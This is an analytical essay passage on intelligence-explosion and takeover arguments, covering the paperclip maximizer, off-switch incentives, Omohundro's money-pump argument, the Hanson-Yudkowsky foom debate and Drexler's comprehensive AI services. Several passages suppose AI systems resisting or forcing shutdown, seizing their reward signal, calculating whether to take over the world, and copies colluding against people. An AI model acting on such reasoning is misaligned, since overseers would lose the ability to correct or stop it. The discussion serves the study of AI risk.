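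AIXI is a model of perfect choice with unlimited computing power, so it has nothing to gain from a faster processor or a better algorithm. It is also separate from the world it acts on, so its actions affect its observations and rewards but cannot change how it thinks.

Muehlhauser and Helm see this separation as a weakness of agents that maximize reward. Such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal. It might also never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. If they are right, this kind of expected-utility maximizer is a poor candidate for starting an intelligence explosion. They have in mind a design whose utility function assigns value to states of the world instead of to a reward signal.

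Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which he described in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, has a utility function of that kind. The example illustrates that a machine can be extremely capable and still have a goal that is worthless to us. Bostrom separately says in the same paper that the final step to superintelligence might take days, because reaching human-level AI looks much harder than going on from there. The paperclip example doesn't depend on that speed, since a machine that took five hundred years to become superintelligent could have the same goal.

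Burden explains that a smaller goal doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the machine has to make a million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it counts again. If the chance of a mistake is 1 per cent after the first count, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth, then after five recounts it is one in ten million. Another recount still raises expected utility slightly, so the machine continues, and it may eventually turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. If each recount reduced utility by even a millionth of the value of success, the machine would stop after four. The outcome therefore depends on a utility function with no such penalty, but designers could easily write one by mistake.

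Nate Soares and his colleagues used the same model to study off switches. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to a maximizer. The maximizer will try to stop people from pressing the switch if being switched off is worth 2, and will try to make them press it if being switched off is worth 12. According to Burden, setting the two values equal instead gives the machine an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go very well. A proof that real systems don't maximize anything would make this work less relevant to them, but it would not change any estimate of how fast they improve.

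### From self-improvement to a utility function

Omohundro connected self-improving machines to expected-utility theory in 2007 and 2008. He argued that a machine with a goal will try to improve itself, and also that a machine able to improve itself will turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer, even if nobody designed it as one.

His reason is that inconsistent preferences are wasteful, as they were for the diner who paid a penny and ended up with the same pizza. Philosophers call a series of trades that exploits such preferences a "money pump".

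Suppose a machine has chip design A and 100 hours of computing time. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, in each case strongly enough to pay an hour for the exchange. A trader offers it three swaps:

1. It gives up A and an hour for B, which leaves 99 hours.
2. It gives up B and an hour for C, which leaves 98 hours.
3. It gives up C and an hour for A, which leaves 97 hours.

The machine has its original design back and three hours less to work with. After 33 rounds it has one hour left.

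According to Omohundro, a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself will find this weakness and remove it, because computing time is useful for its other goals. Natural selection removes only weaknesses that something is already exploiting, but a self-improving machine can look for them in advance. It would fix one inconsistency after another until its choices fitted a utility function.

Omohundro's argument starts from the premise that machines improve themselves and concludes that they will become expected-utility maximizers, so machines may still improve themselves even if the conclusion is false. He predicts consistency only for systems that can change themselves freely. The inconsistency of people, who cannot rewrite their brains, or of present-day AI is therefore only weak evidence against him.

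The argument doesn't determine which preferences the machine would end up with. The machine could break the cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Its favourite becomes C if it reverses its preference for A over C, A if it reverses its preference for B over A, and B if it reverses its preference for C over B.

It could also keep all three preferences and adopt a rule never to spend hours getting back a design it has already given up. It would then refuse the third swap and keep C and 98 hours. The pump stops working, but the preferences still form a cycle, so no utility function over the three designs fits them.

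Repairs also take resources. If finding and fixing the cycle takes ten hours of computing, and no trader is likely to come along, the machine is better off leaving it alone. Arbital accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computing. A sensible self-improver would therefore remove the inconsistencies that hurt it most. It would become more like a maximizer, but might stop well short of being one.

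### The axiom that no money pump supports

The cycle of trades is an argument against only one way of departing from the theory. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a version of the whole argument inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky. He asks whether we should expect AI that is roughly as capable as people to behave as if it maximized expected utility, whatever goes on inside it.

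The mathematics guarantees this for any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
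- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

The argument needs a money pump for every axiom, and Bales points out that nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose a machine that runs a laboratory can get a design ten times as fast as the present one (A), a design twice as fast (B), or a fire that destroys the laboratory (C). It always prefers a certain B to a gamble on A that might end in C, however small the risk. An expected-utility maximizer that ranked A above B and B above C could not do that. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 2 and minus a million, a gamble with a one-in-a-million risk of fire has an expected utility of about 9, which is more than 2. If the fire had a lower utility, the gamble would still be better than B at a small enough risk.

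A trader could get this machine to pay a penny to avoid a 1 per cent risk of fire, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation". The machine may be paying too much, but it gets some safety for its penny, so the loss is not guaranteed. Bales is sceptical of attempts to save the argument by claiming that advanced AI would avoid quasi-exploitation too.

Bales thinks money pumps exist for the other three axioms, though he notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this for the completeness axiom in the case of AI. Bales concludes that the simple argument fails but more careful versions may work.

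The cautious machine could still take part in an intelligence explosion. If it can double the speed of its designs each generation without risking a fire, they will be 1,024 times as fast after ten generations. But if every worthwhile experiment carried a small risk of fire, and stopping carried none, it would never run another experiment. Breaking an axiom can therefore slow a machine down or stop it, depending on which axiom it breaks and what the work involves.

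Bales's version also doesn't need self-improvement, because it assumes that people will work hard to make AI competent and that this work will remove exploitable behaviour. One can therefore argue that AI will maximize expected utility without expecting an intelligence explosion. Good's argument for an explosion, in turn, didn't rely on expected-utility maximization. Bales also suggests that, at least sometimes, working out which goals an AI is likely to develop matters more than finding a formal model of its decisions.

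### Machines that have to trust their successors

Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later studied how a self-improving agent could keep its goals. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes his aim as a decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their own source code.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI named part of this problem "Vingean reflection". An agent building a more intelligent successor cannot predict in detail what the successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. It has to reason about the successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual expected-utility framework fails to capture this, since it requires the agent to evaluate each act by working through its possible outcomes, including everything the successor might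 do.

Some research has studied agents that rely on proofs instead of expected utility. Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Before building it, the machine must prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe, which means trusting its own axioms in advance. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this system proves the statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. The machine therefore cannot give its successor general approval.

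A machine can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, because its own axioms may be strong enough to show that the weaker ones are reliable. But that successor can approve only a machine with still weaker axioms. If the first machine's axioms allow ten such steps, the tenth successor cannot approve another. Each generation might be faster than the last but able to prove less.

Fallenstein and Soares did not think that real machines would rely entirely on proofs. They started from the expectation that machines will build better machines, and studied how the process could be reliable. That expectation would hold even if their formal models were useless, because engineers can test a new machine without proving anything about it.

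### One picture or two

Muehlhauser and Helm present the intelligence explosion and the maximizer together. They replace "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", because people associate intelligence with other good qualities, such as honesty. They ask readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", which will enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles we give it. If we tell it to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience for ever. If we tell it to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.

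Muehlhauser and Helm's genie is dangerous because it is both extremely powerful and completely literal. Its power comes from the intelligence explosion, and its literalness comes from their assumption that the machine has a precise goal and none of our common sense. They compare the genie to the scenario that Good and others predicted, but Good predicted only the power and wrote nothing about a machine that would carry out one fixed moral rule for the rest of time.

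Literalness and power make a frightening combination, and it is reasonable to study them together. But someone who doubts that AI will be literal can still expect it to be powerful. Many current systems learn by adjusting themselves to increase expected reward or reduce expected error, which Burden accepts as maximizing "in some sense". The finished system may not try to maximize anything, though, and may just have learned habits that work well. Some people have therefore dropped the maximizer model and remain just as worried about AI, because they expect competition to favour systems that gain power, even inconsistent ones.

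Drexler expects rapid improvement without a single agent at the centre of it. Whether one machine would end up with the power is a separate dispute, and the answer depends on how far one project could get ahead of the rest.

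## Whether a fast takeoff leaves one system in control

Accounts of the intelligence explosion often go directly from rapid improvement to a machine that rules the world. In a blog post, the mathematician Haggstrom (2013) describes a spiral of ever smarter AIs that leads "within perhaps weeks or even hours" to one that can take over the world. A reader can easily come away believing that the improvement is fast, that it happens in one place, and that the leading system takes control.

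Fast growth, a large lead for one system, and that system taking control are separate claims, and any of them could be true without the others. Hanson's economy of software brains would grow very fast with no single leader. A company whose systems improved by 5 per cent a year more than everyone else's would be about 130 times ahead after a century, which is a huge lead without a fast takeoff. A leader also may not use its lead to take over. The United States did not conquer the world while it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949.

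Good claimed only that improvement would be fast. He wrote about "the first" ultraintelligent machine, but he also imagined an American and a Russian machine deciding to connect themselves into one, so he had no firm view about where the explosion would happen. He thought the danger of a machine taking control depended on how docile it was, and he predicted a machine takeover only in the note he wrote near the end of his life.

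Vinge also claimed that takeoff would be fast, but he thought a superhuman mind would most likely arise from many small processors in a network rather than in a single location. He expected the human era to end, but people could lose control without any one system gaining it.

### How speed turns a head start into a lead

Speed still affects the other two questions. Suppose two projects improve at the same steady rate and one started earlier. Then

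lead = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

where the lead is the ratio of the two projects' capabilities. With a head start of six months and a doubling time of three years, the leader is only about 1.12 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. The rival is six months behind in every case, but the leader can do far more with those six months when growth is fast.

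The formula assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival can copy each improvement a month after the leader makes it, the effective head start is one month. With a one-month doubling time, the lead then falls from a factor of 64 to a factor of 2. Trade has a similar effect, because a leader that sells access to its system earns money but also lets its customers use the system to speed up their own research.

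The formula also assumes that both projects grow at the same pace. If the leader doubles its capability every 30 days and the rival every 20, the rival closes a 64-fold gap in about a year. But growth may be faster than exponential. Under the growth law with an exponent of 2, a project with a six-month head start is 1.5 times as capable as its rival one year before its own curve reaches infinity, and seven times as capable one month before it does.

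A system with a 64-fold lead over each rival may still be weaker than the rest of the world combined. If there are a hundred rivals and their capabilities simply add up, together they outweigh the leader by about 1.6 to 1. Capabilities may not add up like that, since a hundred mediocre chess players together don't play as well as a grandmaster. But being better at designing software also doesn't give the leader 64 times as many factories or soldiers.

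### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI's sudden burst of self-improvement. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its effects would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI, written by programmers, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

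Hanson saw history as long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden accelerations, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing and size, he guessed that the next acceleration would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. At one doubling a month, the economy would be 4,096 times as large after a year. He found it hard to believe that one machine could double its abilities in something like an hour, and so finish before other teams could catch up or react. Later readers have sometimes remembered the argument as one about speed. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting people to improve various technologies gradually over decades or centuries, which fits his view of the past better than his forecast.

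Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI could rewrite its own source code, and so improve the designer as well as the designs. Neither evolution nor human science had done much of that. He added that the AI could grow much faster than any brain. Our ancestors' brains became about five times as large over roughly five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. (It would first need to find that much hardware, of course.)

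This explains why growth might be fast. To explain why one AI would keep the benefits, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would have difficulty sharing what they learn and how they improve themselves. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it. Their thoughts are then in effect written in different languages, even if the two started from identical code. If their designs also differ, each AI can modify itself much more easily than it can turn the modification into something the other can use. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 could get raw data for a new AI program but hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it.

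Earlier in the debate, Hanson had described an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help to improve one another and keep the best ones to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's project, begun in 1962, to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand people. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating an industry. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

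Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the ability to make tools. The distinction is fair because a computer mouse does not make its inventor much cleverer. But it means that Engelbart's failure and the success of the first human brains are both weak guides to AI, and each side preferred the example that supported its case.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers reduce the gap, while a few crucial design choices and prizes that go to whoever takes them first increase it. He observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other, but that the first farmers and industrialists gained much less over their neighbours, mainly because people can copy one another. He expected AI to resemble farming and industry, because new technologies begin with a great variety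 of designs and then settle on standards, and people who start from scratch seldom beat groups that share their improvements.

AI has since moved towards Hanson's picture in one respect. Most leading systems now use variants of one published design, the transformer, and some companies release trained models that anyone can download and adapt. Yudkowsky's observation about 2008 is out of date, although companies that keep their best models private can still protect a lead. Within a company, the barrier he described is even lower, because copies of one model can exchange text and an improved version can replace all of them at once.

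Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve to take over. Hanson supposed that it would have to go from much less capable than one person to as capable as the whole world, which he put at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings. To do that in a week, it would have to double its capability about every three hours. Yudkowsky thought that once the AI could improve itself well, two to six orders of magnitude, or about seven to twenty doublings, might be enough to give it molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He also said that a takeoff lasting two years would suit his argument as well as one lasting a week.

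This difference matters to Hanson's best-known objection. He imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness, and calculated that together they would multiply it about a millionfold. He called that nowhere near enough, whereas Yudkowsky's estimate implies that it would be. But Yudkowsky's lower figure depends on a shortcut through nanotechnology, and if that is slower or harder than he thought, the AI would need other people's factories for much longer. Hanson's question about how many such insights exist, and how quickly anyone could find them, remains a good one.

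None of these arguments about where a takeoff would happen uses utility theory. Whether improvements spread from one laboratory to another depends on code, employees, patents and spies. Yudkowsky does describe minds as "optimization processes", but he says this is an approximation, since neither evolution nor people have consistent utility functions.

### Where utility theory enters the debate

Yudkowsky separated a lead from its use more carefully than many later writers. He called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to leave one party with the option of becoming a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world. The option comes from the technology, he said, and someone who has it may not take it. He distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

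- Progress is smooth, so nobody can take over even if competitors share nothing.
- Progress is steep enough for one competitor to dominate if they share nothing, but sharing prevents it.
- Progress has cliffs, or is so hard to share that one competitor will get the option anyway.

He thought nanotechnology was probably of the middle kind and AI of the last.

He used decision theory to argue that an AI able to take over would do so. In his example, an AI with no concern for people has just gained a decisive lead. It gets 10 units of what it values if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. He called the choice straightforward.

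The answer is less straightforward if a takeover might fail. Suppose failure is worth 0 and success is worth 100 times as much as not trying. The AI should then try if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. But an AI that could get 10 units from trade and 11 from a takeover would need a chance above about 91 per cent. The argument therefore needs a maximizer whose goal can use almost unlimited resources, like the paperclip maximizer's. An AI that wants one faster chip design by March has little to gain from the rest of the universe.

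The argument also works for some agents that do not maximize expected utility. A machine with circular preferences among chip designs could still strongly prefer having the universe to sharing it. Expected utility makes the argument tidier and lets one calculate how much risk the machine would accept, but the argument depends mostly on the machine having a strong and lasting desire for resources.

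Hanson also used theories of rational choice, but to argue for peace. He said that economists understand quite well how completely selfish agents can cooperate, and that to a first approximation their models apply equally to people and AIs. He expected AIs to respect the property rights of people, even rather useless ones, because attacking those rights would threaten the institutions that kept the AIs from fighting each other. If real AIs poorly approximate rational agents, both his argument and Yudkowsky's argument for conquest become weaker.

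Yudkowsky doubted that such institutions would protect anyone who had nothing to offer. AIs that could inspect one another's source code might easily agree to write people out of the legal system. That would be a disaster, and people could lose control this way even if Hanson was right that takeoff would not be local.

### Drexler's explosion without a central agent

Drexler, whose proposal for confining superhuman machines Vinge had criticized, later gave a different account of how AI could improve rapidly. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observes that studies of superintelligence usually assume a system that acts as the mind of a rational, utility-directed agent. He starts instead with AI research. If this research consists of tasks, and AI can do more and more of them, then AI can speed up its own development without anyone building such a mind.

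In a simple version, one program proposes designs for neural networks, another writes the code to train them, another prepares the data, and another tests the results. When the tests find a better programming system, it replaces the old one, and the next round goes faster. Each program finishes its task and returns the result. None makes plans about the wider world, and none needs information showing that the whole process is improving itself. If each round makes the process 20 per cent faster and the first takes a month, ten rounds take a little over five months.

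Drexler calls the general idea "comprehensive AI services". One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general superintelligence could. It could include agents as products for particular jobs, but progress would not depend on them. He argues that this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that a self-rewriting agent has no natural role in it. People could set goals and monitor the work from outside the fastest part of the research process, so their supervision would not have to slow it down.

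He accepts that one can model a single service as a rational agent, and says that even a trivial agent can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But a system made of rational agents need not maximize any utility function of its own. The network that voted on designs A, B and C, for example, ended up with circular preferences.

Drexler's system is distributed in the sense that its work is divided among many parts, but a single company could own all of them. If the company's services doubled in capability every month and it kept them secret, a six-month head start would make them 64 times as capable as a rival's. The services model therefore removes the central agent, but the explosion could still be as local as Yudkowsky feared.

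### Whether agents would beat services

One reply to Drexler is that agents may outcompete services. If a research project involves 200 decisions, and at each one a service waits an hour for a person to approve the next step, the project takes five working weeks longer. A rival that lets an agent make the decisions saves those weeks in every project, and if progress is fast, five weeks is a large lead. Drexler would answer that people can supervise without approving every step. That seems right for routine decisions, but the more choices a company leaves to the system between checks, the more the system resembles an agent.

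A related objection is that research doesn't divide neatly into services. Yudkowsky had already raised this in 2008 against the idea of many specialized AIs that match a person's abilities only as a group. He argued that biology research draws on so many general abilities that a machine good at it would also be good at other things. He compared expecting otherwise to expecting an economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He also thought that one large mind would do better than many small ones that have to explain themselves to each other, just as four chimpanzees do not add up to one person.

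Drexler answers the claim that broad ability brings broad goals by separating what a system knows from what it tries to do. A translation program may need to know a lot about medicine, law and cookery, but its task is still to translate the text it is given. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that a divided system would work as well as a unified one, which is a practical question that argument alone can't settle.

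The way AI companies now use their own models in research partly fits both pictures. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and give each a limited task, as Drexler would expect. But within its task, a copy may plan for hours, write and run code, and decide what to try next, as an agent does. Many such agents can speed up research, but we can't tell from their number alone whether they would ever act together for a purpose nobody gave them.

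Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile and that developers can disrupt it, for example by using systems that differ from one another and check each other's work. His argument is weakest for thousands of copies of the same model, which are likely to share blind spots. He also admits that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services. But such an agent would appear in a world that already had very capable services to use against it, so its lead would be smaller than it would be without them.

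### What the maximizer picture adds

If we assume that the leading system is an expected-utility maximizer, it has a motive to seek control and a reason to hold together as a single actor, even if it consists of a million copies in different buildings. A fast, local takeoff does not provide that motive or that reason.

If each copy wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter who makes them, the copies can disagree only about facts. Each will let itself be switched off if the others can use its processor better, and none has any reason to betray the rest. This would give them a great advantage over an army or a company, which has to pay its members, watch them and settle their quarrels.

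However, this unity comes from what the copies value, and maximization alone does not guarantee it. If each copy wants its own machine to make as many paperclips as possible, a thousand perfect maximizers would be rivals, like the two AIs in Salib's example. Copies with somewhat inconsistent preferences, on the other hand, might cooperate very well if they all accepted orders from the same source. So we can predict a single actor from maximization only if we also assume that the copies share a goal about the world as a whole.

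### The aims of the owners

A person could use obedient software to take control. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate, argued that this could happen in Hanson's scenario. If software copies of human brains were obedient enough for people to keep their wealth, they would also be obedient enough for somebody to use them "to aggressively create a global singleton". The same reasoning applies to Drexler's services, which become more useful to an owner who wants to take over as they get better at doing only what their owners ask.

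The owners need not be unusually ambitious to seize control, because fear of what a rival will do is enough. Hanson warned that a group which believed it was in a total war over technology would refuse to share and would turn its breakthrough into military power, and that others would then have to treat the contest as a war too. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson compared it to a ring on a pedestal that made its holder invincible. He said he would take the ring himself if somebody else was about to seize it and he thought he would use it better.

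Utility theory describes such people badly, but they can still act decisively. As rulers, though, they have weaknesses that a unified set of machines would lack, because they quarrel, change their minds, leak secrets and die. Until now, to rule, a small group has also needed thousands of soldiers, engineers and officials, any of whom might refuse to help. The group could remove that safeguard by replacing those people with obedient machines that have no preferences about who governs.
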